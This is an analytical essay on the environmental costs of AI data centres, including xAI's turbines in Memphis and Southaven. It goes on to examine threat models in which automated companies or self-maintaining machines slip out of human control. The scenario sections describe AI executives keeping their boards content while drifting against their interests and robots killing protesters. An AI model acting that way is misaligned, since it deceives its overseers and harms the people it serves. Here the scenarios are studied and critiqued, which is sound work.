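The critics' own evidence concerns nitrogen dioxide. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average concentrations in South Memphis had risen by 3%, and peaks beside the data centre by 79%. Blavity reports that peaks rose by 9% in Boxtown, the nearest neighbourhood. A few days of unusual weather can change a peak far more than an average, so the 79% rise is weak evidence about what people normally breathe.

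These findings are compatible, since one satellite comparison covered particles and the other covered a gas that turbines emit directly. The model's result also depends on xAI's figures being accurate, as The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are* stresses. The company reported 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year, and Reuters' estimate for 30 turbines in Southaven is about forty times higher, so a reassuring result for the first site is weak evidence about the second. Tests beside a turbine would also miss some of the harm, because ozone forms over hours in sunlight as the exhaust drifts away.

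Residents have since set up their own monitors. Stephenson (2026), in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*, reports that fine particles at all three sites averaged more than the EPA's annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre between November and March, and over 15 at one of them. According to the Memphis Flyer, the county health department objected that the EPA does not approve these low-cost monitors for regulation and that weather can distort their readings. The researchers had checked the monitors against approved instruments for a month. Even if the readings are right, they cover only four months, and the area also has a refinery, factories and other power plants, so they don't show how much xAI added to the pollution.

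### The price of controls and the price of waiting

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Suppose, for illustration, that catalytic controls cost $100 per kilowatt of generating capacity. Fitting them to the 1.4 gigawatts that WPLN counted would cost $140 million, or 0.7% of the investment. At three times that price they would still cost only about 2%. The company was already spending comparable sums in Memphis on things other than clean air, including $35 million on an electrical substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant, as Fortune (2025) reports.

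Delay would cost xAI far more than the controls or fines. If $20 billion of buildings and chips loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day wastes about $11 million, and two weeks of waiting cost more than the controls. Reuters reports that a federal permit could have taken years. Mississippi is penalising xAI for a separate offence, starting construction without permits meant to keep polluted runoff out of streams, and the maximum fine is $25,000 a day. The company has told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. On the same assumptions, xAI would lose that much by leaving the site idle for about thirteen hours.

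This arithmetic explains why a company would avoid waiting for a permit, but it explains running turbines without controls only if fitting the controls would also have caused delay.

xAI's record suggests that it bought protection mostly under pressure. In its favour, it applied for the Memphis permit at a time when the county was not demanding one for the temporary turbines, and some months before the NAACP threatened to sue. But local groups had been complaining since the previous August, and xAI needed a permit to keep turbines there permanently. What it did in Southaven is more telling. It had just won approval for turbines with controls, and it then installed dozens more a few miles away, many of them without any.

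SpaceX did not promise to remove the temporary turbines until 30 July 2026, after the lawsuit and two days after a critical letter from a senior congressman, as Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports. In the same statement, the company said it was investing in emission controls for mobile turbines. A permitted plant was due to replace the temporary turbines anyway, so the pressure may have mainly changed the date of their removal. The last of them should be gone by July 2027, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas* (2026).

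Pressure could work because xAI is a human company. Its managers need breathable air as much as anyone in Southaven, even if they live elsewhere. Judges can order it to stop, voters can replace the officials who regulate it, and customers such as Anthropic and Google can take their business away. Machine industry might not answer to any of these people. It might also have been built to care about human health in a way that no company is, and the Memphis case is not evidence either way.

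Even so, these restraints gave little protection to the people closest to the turbines. Residents across the state line in Tennessee have no say in Mississippi's permits, and about 94% of those within five miles of the site are Black. The federal government could have protected them but sided with the company on national security grounds, an argument any government could make if it feared a rival was building faster.

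### Do data centres heat the land around them?

Data centres also release heat. In *The data heat island effect* (2026), Andrea Marinoni and colleagues used satellite readings from 2004 to 2024 to argue that land becomes 2 °C hotter on average after a data centre opens, and 9 °C hotter in extreme cases. They reported 1 °C of warming as far as 4.5 km away and some effect out to 10 km, and that 343 million people live within 10 km of a data centre.

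The blogger Andy Masley replied that the satellites had measured the buildings themselves. The satellites record surface temperature, and roofs and car parks get much hotter in the sun than grass. Each reading is the average for a square about 500 metres across. If built surfaces are 20 °C hotter than grass, covering a tenth of the square with them raises the average by 2 °C, even though the remaining grass is no warmer.

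Masley then worked out how much waste heat could warm the ground. In symbols, his calculation is

ΔT = f·P / (A·h),

where *P* is the power the data centre uses, *f* the share of its heat that reaches the ground, *A* the area of ground, and *h* the extra heat a square metre loses for each degree it warms. For a data centre using 100 megawatts, a circle 1.6 km in radius and an *h* of 12.5 watts, the warming is 1 °C if every bit of the heat goes into the ground. The paper reports 1.5 °C over that area. Masley thinks 2% to 5% is a generous estimate of the real share, which gives 0.02 to 0.05 °C. That share is a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it.

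Masley admits he is puzzled that the temperature jumps when a data centre opens, even though its buildings go up over many months before that. He first suggested that builders add the roofs last, but withdrew the idea after readers who knew more about construction objected. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators fill a data centre with servers gradually and the measured temperature levels off within a month. Comparing data centres with new warehouses of the same size would help settle this. Until someone does, Masley's explanation is the better one for the sites in the study. Much larger sites could be different, because by his formula a site using a gigawatt would warm the ground nearby by 0.2 to 0.5 °C.

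### Water and electricity in proportion

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.45 million joules, so a one-gigawatt site that shed all its heat this way would use about 35 million litres a day. That is a lot for a small town to supply, but seven square kilometres of irrigated maize can use as much in summer, when the crop can lose about 5 mm of water a day. Sealed cooling loops and dry air coolers need much less water, though they usually need more electricity. Masley rejects the claim that data centres in normal operation are depriving their neighbours of water. The arithmetic supports him in most places, though a site drawing on a small or shrinking aquifer could still do harm.

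Data centres' electricity use is also modest worldwide but very large in particular places. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If the 59 Southaven turbines ran all year, they would generate about 12 terawatt-hours, or 0.04% of the world's total, and release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases, about as much as the energy use of nearly a million American homes.

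Meta is building a data centre in Louisiana that will draw 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days (Nolan, 2025, *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How*). Nolan argues that companies choose gas largely because gas plants are quick to build. The three gas plants that will power Meta's site have a planned life of 30 years, so they could still be emitting carbon dioxide in the 2050s.

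## Critch's scenarios of farmland turned over to machines

Data centres and their power plants still occupy a tiny part of the world's land. Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, has written scenarios in which machine industry takes much more, including farmland. He published the first, the Production Web, in 2021. In 2025 he and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wrote another, in which solar panels replace crops. Both are stories rather than forecasts, so they are mainly useful for showing which steps would have to go wrong.

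### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, work and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers start to lose business, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

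Automated companies negotiate faster with one another than with companies run by people, and they begin to trade mostly among themselves. Some deal in materials, property, construction and utilities, while others are manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. Together they can make everything they need, forming a closed loop called the Production Web. Within a few years they replace most of their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

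People then lose track of what the companies are doing. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors no paper trail. The companies' own directors can't tell whether they are serving people or only keeping people content. Courts are little help, because American antitrust law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, and these companies sell excellent goods very cheaply.

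By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer gain anything by pleasing people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, gradually run down until nobody can live. (The air holds so much oxygen that it would be by far the slowest of the three to go.)

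Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, adding damage to the climate and making the ending less certain. At best, people shut the companies down and then endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence. Famine could occur even if no farmland were lost, because if automated companies grow, process and deliver most food, shutting them down could leave people to starve. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

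They also give an example from nature of a closed loop that harms outsiders. Algal blooms live on sunlight and materials from the sea, and sometimes produce toxins that harm sea life and swimmers. The algae get nothing from the swimmers, so the swimmers have nothing to withhold.

### Competitive pressure as the cause

Critch wrote several versions of the Production Web to show that the outcome depends little on who does what. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, whereas in the original the companies bypassed the banks. People die out in every version. Critch calls such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

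In the Production Web, competitive pressure has this effect because companies that automate slowly lose business to faster ones, whoever owns them and whatever software they use. Correcting the aims of one AI system, or closing one company, would achieve little because another would take its place. Critch still recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction, as well as reducing the pressure to produce.

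Governments also compete. In the version with automated banks, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while strict countries relax their rules or decline. In a harsher retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated companies leave a country that regulates them or stop trading with it, and voters blame politicians for the unemployment and lost tax revenue.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn part of this reasoning into a formal model. *N* identical firms each choose what share of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm an amount *s*. But the worker who loses that job spends less, which costs the whole industry ℓ in sales, and the firm that automated bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss. If *k* measures how quickly further jobs become harder to automate, each firm automates the share

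α = (s − ℓ/N) / k,

whereas firms deciding together would choose (s − ℓ)/k. Take a worker who costs 1 and an AI system that does the same job for 0.3, so that *s* is 0.7. If laid-off workers replace 30% of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's goods, ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms and a *k* of 1, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, although all seven would make more profit at 35%.

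All the firms can see this coming, but each still chooses 65% because that is its best choice whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation would close the gap, but that a universal basic income would not, because it would leave the gain from automating unchanged.

The model supports Critch's claim that a process can harm everyone in it without anyone wanting the harm. But the harm in the model is lost sales, and every firm bears at least a small part of it. A firm whose machines and customers have no use for farmland would lose nothing if the farmland were lost, however many rivals it had, so a monopoly could ruin it as readily as seven competitors. Competition can explain why companies that try to spare people might fail, but it doesn't by itself explain how companies stop working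 for people in the first place, which is the point Critch's critics have challenged most.

### Unintentional omnicide

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans and sorts such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The scenario in which no one intends to kill begins in 2026, when language models routinely handle business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are patient, attractive and good at keeping secrets, and many people come to regard them as friends.

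By the end of the decade, some places give robots legal rights like those of humans, and some ban owning the more intelligent ones because they consider it a form of slavery. AI systems advise politicians, then run for office in some countries. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon outperform people at almost all remaining work and become the world's main producers and consumers, leaving humans a minority of both customers and voters.

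Farming then starts to disappear, because land in one region after another earns more under solar panels and other equipment for machines than under crops. Food supplies shrink and fewer people can afford a meal. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines. People protest, but they have no money or votes. When some turn to violence, robots kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years after the world gives up agriculture.

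| | Production Web | Unintentional omnicide |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Automated companies that boards and regulators can no longer follow | Whoever profits from the land, in countries where robots outvote people |
| What runs out first | No clear order among land, water and oxygen | Food |
| How people lose control | They depend on the companies and cannot understand them | They lose their wages, then their political majority |
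| Intent to harm | None | None at first, but robots later kill violent protesters |

People in the later story can see exactly what is happening to them, so it is harder to blame the outcome on opaque software. They lose because they have become poor and few. The killing of protesters also means the harm is only partly "unintentional". Only the starvation fits the idea of exclusion without competition, and it fits imperfectly because people and robots are bidding for the same fields.

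The robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story pledge to donate their earnings to charity when they join the workforce, which fits badly with the ending. If even a small part of that money bought food, people could outbid some of the solar companies. For the ending to follow, the pledges would have to lapse or the charities would have to spend the money on something other than keeping people alive, and neither happens in the story.

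### What one hectare earns

Critch and Tsimerman give no figures for replacing crops with solar panels, so the table shows a rough calculation based on round numbers for a good American maize field and a large solar farm in a sunny place.

| One hectare, one year | Maize | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 11 tonnes of grain | 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity |
| Price | $170 per tonne | $40 per MWh |
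| Revenue | About $1,900 | $40,000 |
| Energy | About 47 MWh, as food | 1,000 MWh, as electricity |

The panels bring in about 21 times as much money and energy as the maize. The energy gap is wider for machines, because they would have to burn the maize. A power plant that converted 35% of its heat into electricity would get about 16 MWh from the crop, a sixtieth of what the panels supply. But the maize contains enough calories to feed about 44 adults for a year.

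Solar panels are expensive, so a landowner can earn much less than the revenue they bring in. If covering a hectare costs $500,000, the panels last 30 years and the investor pays 5% interest, repayments come to about $32,500 a year. Upkeep might cost another $5,000, leaving $2,500 to pay for the land. Seed, fertiliser, fuel and machinery also use up most of the revenue from maize, and might leave $500. On these assumptions, a solar company can outbid a maize farmer for a particular field if the grid can take the power.

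But solar companies need little cropland. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Panels could generate that much on 30 million hectares, or 2% of the roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland worldwide. Well before panels covered that much land, those in any one region would produce more electricity at midday than customers could use, and the price of their electricity would fall. Companies can also build on roofs and in deserts.

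Food prices, by contrast, rise as farmers give up fields, because people cut back on many other things before they eat less. The remaining fields then earn more. With the figures above, a maize farmer could match the solar company's $2,500 if the price of maize rose by about $180 a tonne, which would roughly double it. The rise would cost each of the 44 people fed by that hectare about $45 a year. Most people could pay that, though it would hurt the poorest badly. Farming survives today because electricity demand is limited and hungry people have money, and both would have to change before panels could displace it.

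Growth could change the first of these. Panels on all the world's cropland would generate

1.5 billion hectares × 1,000 MWh = 1.5 million terawatt-hours

a year, about 50 times what the world uses now. Reaching 50 times takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings. If electricity use grew by 3% a year, that would take about 130 years. If machine industry doubled its use every year, it would take less than six.

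Filling deserts first would delay this only a little. The Sahara covers about 900 million hectares, enough to supply 30 times today's electricity use at the same output per hectare. Adding it to the cropland raises the total from 50 times today's use to 80, about two thirds of another doubling. That adds 16 years at 3% growth, or about eight months if use doubles every year. The calculation assumes that all the new electricity comes from panels on land. Nuclear reactors or panels in space would leave more room for crops, but an industry that kept doubling would reach other limits soon afterwards.

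### Who would still pay for food

Even an economy with no human workers could go on growing food, if people had the money to buy it. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, describes one in which machines do all the work and all the managing, yet production still serves people. Its objective is to maximise

Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where *xᵢ* is the net output of each good and *pᵢ* the price at which human consumers buy all of it. A good that people never buy, such as an engine that goes into a car, has a *p* of zero. It gets only a "shadow price", which the optimisation assigns according to how much the good helps to make things that people do buy.

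In McAllester's economy, panels would replace maize on a field only if people valued what the electricity produced more than they valued the grain. Machines could use enormous amounts of power, but their own demand would not count. McAllester adapts a result by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that competing profit-seekers can reach the same optimum as a central planner. Competition and complete automation are therefore not enough to starve people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the danger comes when robots start earning and spending for themselves, so that their purchases count as much as human ones.

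McAllester's economy still wouldn't feed everyone. He acknowledges that weighting goods by price gives rich people more say than poor people, and a person with no income has no say at all. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a related warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that machines which replace workers and multiply quickly could make basic necessities unaffordable. Famines have happened while food was for sale nearby, as in the 1840s, when Ireland exported grain while tenants who could not afford it starved. People might also become too weak to defend their property.

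Land is the property that matters most here. People own nearly all the world's farmland, directly or through companies and governments, and would collect the rent if machine industry rented it. If solar companies rented half of all cropland at $2,500 a hectare, they would pay about $1.9 trillion a year, or more than $230 for every person alive. That is more than enough to buy a person's calories for a year in maize, which would cost about $90 even at double today's price. But most people own no farmland and would receive a share of the rent only if governments taxed it or owners gave it away, so human ownership protects landowners far better than everyone else.

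Governments have strong reasons to intervene. Italy restricted solar panels on farmland in 2024, when they covered only a very small share of it. Several countries, including India, banned rice exports when prices jumped in 2007 and 2008. The threat that industry will leave is also weaker here than in *The AI Risk Spectrum*'s retelling, because a company can move a factory to a country with looser rules but can't move farmland. A country that reserved its fields for crops would lose some investment but keep its food supply. Countries that import most of their food could not protect themselves this way.

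Farmland would be lost, then, only if governments stopped acting for the people who need it. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots outvote humans, so human voters and legislators must first have given the vote to beings that factories can produce by the million. The ease of making new voters would give even people who thought robots were conscious an obvious reason to hesitate. In the 2021 story, governments are too slow and too dependent on the companies to act, which is easier to believe. Critch and Russell point to oil companies, which people built and which governments have found very hard to regulate. But oil companies have had the support of billions of customers, which a company taking away people's food would lack.

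Some readers also doubted that the process would be so fast. A review under Critch's post accepted its main idea but objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Such friction would delay the Production Web, but would stop it only if people used the extra time to make rules.

### Would companies starve their own shareholders?

Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments. If each company's AI system works for its shareholders, the proceeds still belong to people, even if the company automates completely, trades at machine speed and reinvests nearly everything. If food becomes desperately short, the shareholders will want food, and their AI systems should put as much effort into getting it as they put into building factories. Christiano couldn't see when such a company would start using its resources against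 its owners. He thought the story relied on an unstated assumption that the AI systems were misaligned.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first an automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the directors correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them, even after it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but a board that kept them while others didn't would put its company at a disadvantage. Antitrust law makes it harder for the boards to agree. In this account the AI system followed instructions throughout, but bargaining between companies failed.

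Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI system that keeps its directors content from day to day while drifting towards their deaths is a central example of misalignment. He also thought competition was too weak to force this drift, since owners need to spend so little to stay alive. He estimated that a group that saves 95% of its income in a world that saves 99% would lose about half its share of the world's wealth while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If anything, this overstates the loss, because if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the group keeps 10,000 to the power of −0.04/0.99, or about 69%, of its original share.

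Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that the United States, its allies and China are few enough to reach an agreement and powerful enough to enforce it. He argued that their leaders would die along with everyone else, and that honest AI advisers would tell them this. Critch still put the chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control between competing cultures at 10% or more this century. He worried that a group that cared only about production could spread inside each culture in steps too small to alarm its leaders. Christiano asked why that group would outcompete people who also invested but cared about human welfare. Critch answered that simple aims are easier to coordinate on than complicated human values. That does not settle the question, because companies that share an interest in production are still rivals over profit, as Christiano pointed out, and have no obvious reason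 to help one another.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) later proposed a cause to which the objection about shareholders does not apply. He expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, some from misanthropy or short-sightedness and others because they see AI systems as humanity's children. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly and still build an economy with no place for people, because the owners would not object. He now puts the chance of gradual extinction after the arrival of human-level AI at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first such systems. His evidence for the attitude comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is reason to think some AI developers hold it but a weak basis for predicting who will control the world's land.

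Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as farming and health care, so that powerful businesses have an interest in keeping their customers alive. A LessWrong commenter on that essay asked how people could protect such industries after losing all economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. Another commenter replied that most power today belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction, and that the harder task would be convincing them it was coming.

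## Breathable air in a machine economy

In Critch's Production Web, oxygen runs down because the machines don't need it. Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research programmes, and his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, go further. They argue that machines able to maintain themselves would gradually push the whole Earth towards conditions that suit hardware and kill living bodies, even if the AI systems running them started out with the goal of protecting people. They call this "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a machine or a body is made of.

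### Selection among machine parts

Ellen's reasoning in *The Control Problem* starts from the fact that every part eventually wears out. An industry without human workers therefore has to make its own replacements, and its mines, chemical plants and chip factories have to provide the conditions for making them. Chips are made in furnaces and chemical baths that would kill a person, whose body must stay near room temperature for life. In the discussion under *The Control Problem*, Ellen lists "extreme temperatures, low oxygen and water, and toxic chemicals" among the conditions that hardware needs to last and spread.

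The AI systems in this argument don't plan to poison anyone. The environment changes because of natural selection among components, including software. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out nine steps, which shorten to six:

1. Self-maintaining machinery keeps changing as it learns, repairs itself and replaces its parts.
2. No control system can foresee all the effects of those changes.
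3. Some changed parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them.
4. Such parts become more common, whatever purpose the whole system had at the start.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
6. Hardware and living bodies need incompatible conditions, so the growth of one eventually destroys the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that one factory control program in a million skips a costly air filter, and that its factories therefore make 1% more copies of it in each production cycle. It would make up half of all the programs after about 1,400 cycles, or roughly 115 years if a cycle takes a month. Now suppose that inspectors find and replace a share *r* of the copies in every cycle. A variant with an advantage *s* spreads only if

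(1 + s)(1 − r) > 1.

If *s* is 1%, replacing 1% of the copies per cycle is just enough to stop it. In these terms, step 5 is the claim that *r* will always be too low to stop some harmful variants.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes a related, better-known argument. It applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection (individuals vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of successors) to AI systems, and concludes that the danger is then "a question of degree". The danger it describes is that selection favours selfish behaviour, which could happen even if machines and people needed the same air.

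### Could the machines correct the drift?

Ellen and Landry's claim goes well beyond a question of degree. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, concludes that any use of artificial general intelligence must eventually end all carbon-based life. That conclusion depends on step 5 of the argument. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not prove this step and aims only to show that the argument is plausible.

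Critics in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* replied that small errors need not add up. They argued that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent system could maintain more backups. Ellen accepted this for aircraft, but pointed out that their software is not constantly changing. Another defender of the argument cited the door panel that came off a Boeing aircraft in flight, even though two earlier disasters had given the company good reason to tighten its checks.

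In response to *The Control Problem*, a critic argued that an AI system that cared about people would foresee the drift and choose a different policy. The critic added that the system could use error-correcting codes to copy itself almost without error, and that without variation there is nothing to select. Ellen answered that these codes protect individual bits, but a perfectly copied program can still have harmful effects that nobody has defined as errors. Inspection also leaves behind any variants the inspectors cannot detect.

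That reply is somewhat persuasive for subtle harms but weak for air. An industry that wanted breathable air could measure the air and shut down whatever was changing it, without tracing every effect of every component, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling every draught. Changes in oxygen and carbon dioxide are easy to detect long before they become dangerous. Landry estimates that selection could cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why it would be fast, such as the short time needed to make a new part, but does not give a calculation.

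Selection also does little to favour machines that deliberately change the whole atmosphere. A factory that removed oxygen from the world's air would bear the full cost, but its rivals' equipment would rust less too. It could keep the benefit to itself by removing oxygen only from its own clean rooms. Selection should therefore favour factories that make useful changes to the air inside their walls and carelessly dump waste outside, so by-products are a more likely danger than deliberate changes to the atmosphere.

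Other critics suggested that the machines might leave Earth, live in symbiosis with people or restrain themselves. One cited India, where most Hindus have long avoided eating cows, as an example of restraint. Ellen replied that some machines would always stay behind, and that people restrain themselves partly because they depend on the living world. A commenter on Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI system that understood the problem could move itself onto biological hardware. None of these proposals is certain to work, but Ellen and Landry's argument requires all of them to fail.

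### Burning the living world and the fossil fuels

The atmosphere has a mass of about 5.1 million gigatonnes (Gt, billions of tonnes) and contains 1.2 million Gt of oxygen, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles. Burning *C* grams of carbon uses up the share

f = k·C / (12 × 3.7 × 10¹⁹),

where 12 is the mass of a mole of carbon in grams and *k* is the number of oxygen molecules used per carbon atom. For pure carbon *k* is 1. It is higher for fuels that also contain hydrogen, at roughly 1.1 for wood, 1.2 for coal and nearly 2 for natural gas.

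*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 Gt of carbon. The Global Carbon Project puts fossil fuel reserves, which companies could extract profitably today, at about 900 Gt. A high estimate for all fossil fuels that people might ever extract is 10,000 Gt, the amount that Winkelmann and colleagues (2015) used to model the melting of Antarctica. The last column adds the carbon dioxide from each fire to today's level of about 430 parts per million (ppm).

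| Stock burned | Carbon | Share of the oxygen used | Carbon dioxide if all of it stayed in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 550 Gt | 0.14% | 690 ppm |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 900 Gt | 0.27% | 850 ppm |
| All fossil fuels, high estimate | 10,000 Gt | 2.7% | 5,100 ppm |

Burning every living thing would reduce the oxygen in each breath about as much as climbing to the fourth floor of a building. People would starve or burn to death long before they noticed any difference in their breathing. Burning all the fossil fuels would reduce the oxygen about as much as climbing 230 metres.

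The carbon dioxide figures are upper limits, since the sea and plants now absorb about half of what people emit, though they would absorb a smaller share of a faster release. People burn about 10 Gt of fossil carbon a year. An industry that started at that rate and doubled it every year would burn 10,000 Gt in ten years.

Killing the plants would not quickly suffocate people either. Animals, microbes and the plants themselves use almost all the oxygen that photosynthesis produces each year. If the plants died, the rotting of dead wood and organic matter in soil would use well under 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the weathering of rocks would take millions of years to use up the rest.

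### Metals and rust

Metal production looks at first like another drain on oxygen, but its effect depends on the method. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide. A blast furnace burns coke, a fuel made from coal, to make carbon monoxide, which then pulls the oxygen out of the ore:

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The oxygen from the ore ends up in carbon dioxide, and burning the coke uses some from the air as well. An industry running on solar power could split the ore with electricity instead, which releases the oxygen as a gas:

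2Fe₂O₃ → 4Fe + 3O₂

Rusting reverses this second reaction (though real rust also contains water), so making iron with electricity and later letting it rust has no lasting effect on the air. A tonne of iron takes up about 0.43 tonnes of oxygen as it rusts. If all the steel the world makes in a year, about 1.9 Gt, rusted completely, it would take up less than a millionth of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

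Splitting rock into silicon and aluminium with electricity would release about a tonne of oxygen for each tonne of product. A machine industry that made solar panels and robots this way would add oxygen to the air, whereas Ellen expects hardware to need less of it. To lower the oxygen level, industry has to expose material that can still react with oxygen, such as coal or the partly oxidised iron in fresh basalt. If a tenth of the basalt were iron oxide of this kind, absorbing all the oxygen in the air would take crushing a layer 250 metres thick, over an area as large as all the world's land, to powder.

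### Which change would harm people first?

Normal air is 20.9% oxygen, and American workplace rules treat air with less than 19.5% as deficient. That limit is cautious, since at sea level judgement begins to suffer below about 16%, and people lose consciousness below about 10%. People in La Rinconada, Peru, live at 5,100 metres with little more than half the oxygen pressure at sea level, although they have had time to adapt and many suffer from chronic mountain sickness.

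The comparison below shows the amount of each gas that industry would have to remove or add for air everywhere on Earth to reach American safety agencies' workplace limits.

| Gas | Normal level | Workplace limit | Immediately dangerous | Change needed worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 20.9% | 19.5% | Below about 10% | Remove about 80,000 Gt |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.043% | 0.5% over a working day | 4% | Add about 36,000 Gt |
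| Carbon monoxide | About 0.00001% | 0.005% over a working day | 0.12% | Add about 250 Gt |

Fire cannot make the air short of oxygen without first raising carbon dioxide to dangerous levels. Burning carbon replaces each oxygen molecule with about one molecule of carbon dioxide, so burning enough coal to lower oxygen to 19.5% would raise carbon dioxide to about 1.2%. That is more than twice the workplace limit, and people would breathe it day and night. Submarine crews live for months at several thousand ppm, but nobody has studied children growing up at that level, and experiments on whether 1,000 to 2,500 ppm impairs thinking have given mixed results.

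Carbon dioxide would do its worst damage earlier, by warming the planet. At 5,100 ppm, people could still breathe the air without immediate harm, but the concentration would have doubled more than four times from its preindustrial level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 3 °C of warming per doubling, which gives over 12 °C. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) estimated that warming of 11 or 12 °C would expose most of the places where people now live to fatal humid heat.

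Toxic gases need far smaller quantities. Carbon monoxide barely affects motors or chips, but it displaces oxygen from haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. At equilibrium,

blocked haemoglobin / working haemoglobin = M × (carbon monoxide pressure / oxygen pressure),

with an *M* of about 230. The oxygen level deep in the lungs is about 13.5%, so air containing 0.1% carbon monoxide would eventually block more than 60% of a person's haemoglobin, which is usually fatal. Losing 0.1% of the oxygen in the air would have no effect anyone could feel.

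Carbon monoxide is nevertheless unlikely to poison the whole world, because other chemicals in the air destroy most of it within a few months. The people at risk live near the source, like the residents put at risk by nitrogen oxides from xAI's turbines. A pollutant would have to last longer to poison everyone slowly. Perfluorooctanoic acid, a compound that factories used to make non-stick coatings, does not break down in nature. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency limited it to four parts per trillion in American drinking water. A release of 440 tonnes, spread evenly through a year's rain over land, would bring that rain up to the limit. This would not kill people outright, because the limit guards against diseases such as cancer over a lifetime, and filters can remove the compound. But a growing industry could release much more than 440 tonnes.

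Toxic by-products would probably be the first thing to harm people near factories, and carbon dioxide the first to harm people worldwide if the industry burned fossil fuels. Lack of oxygen would harm people only much later. An industry running on sunlight or nuclear power could avoid most of the carbon dioxide but might still poison its surroundings.

### Removing the oxygen on purpose

Industrial by-products could make the air harmful to people even if machines gained nothing from the change. A machine industry with no use for oxygen might also remove it deliberately to reduce corrosion. NACE International, an association of corrosion engineers, estimated in 2016 that corrosion costs the world $2.5 trillion a year, or 3.4% of global output.

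Large plants that separate oxygen from air use about 200 kilowatt-hours per tonne. At that rate, removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere would take about 240 million terawatt-hours, or 8,000 years of the world's present electricity output. If that output doubled thirteen times, industry could do the separation in a year, so the energy requirement alone doesn't rule it out. The liquid oxygen would fill a million cubic kilometres, about a quarter of the volume of the Mediterranean, and the industry would have to keep it cold or bind it chemically to stop it escaping.

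But sealing equipment takes far less energy. If machines occupied buildings ten metres high covering a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, and filling each cubic metre with nitrogen took 0.3 kilowatt-hours, filling them all would take 3,000 terawatt-hours. That is a tenth of the world's yearly electricity use and one eighty-thousandth of the energy needed to clear the atmosphere. Paint and zinc coatings can protect most of what stands outdoors for decades.

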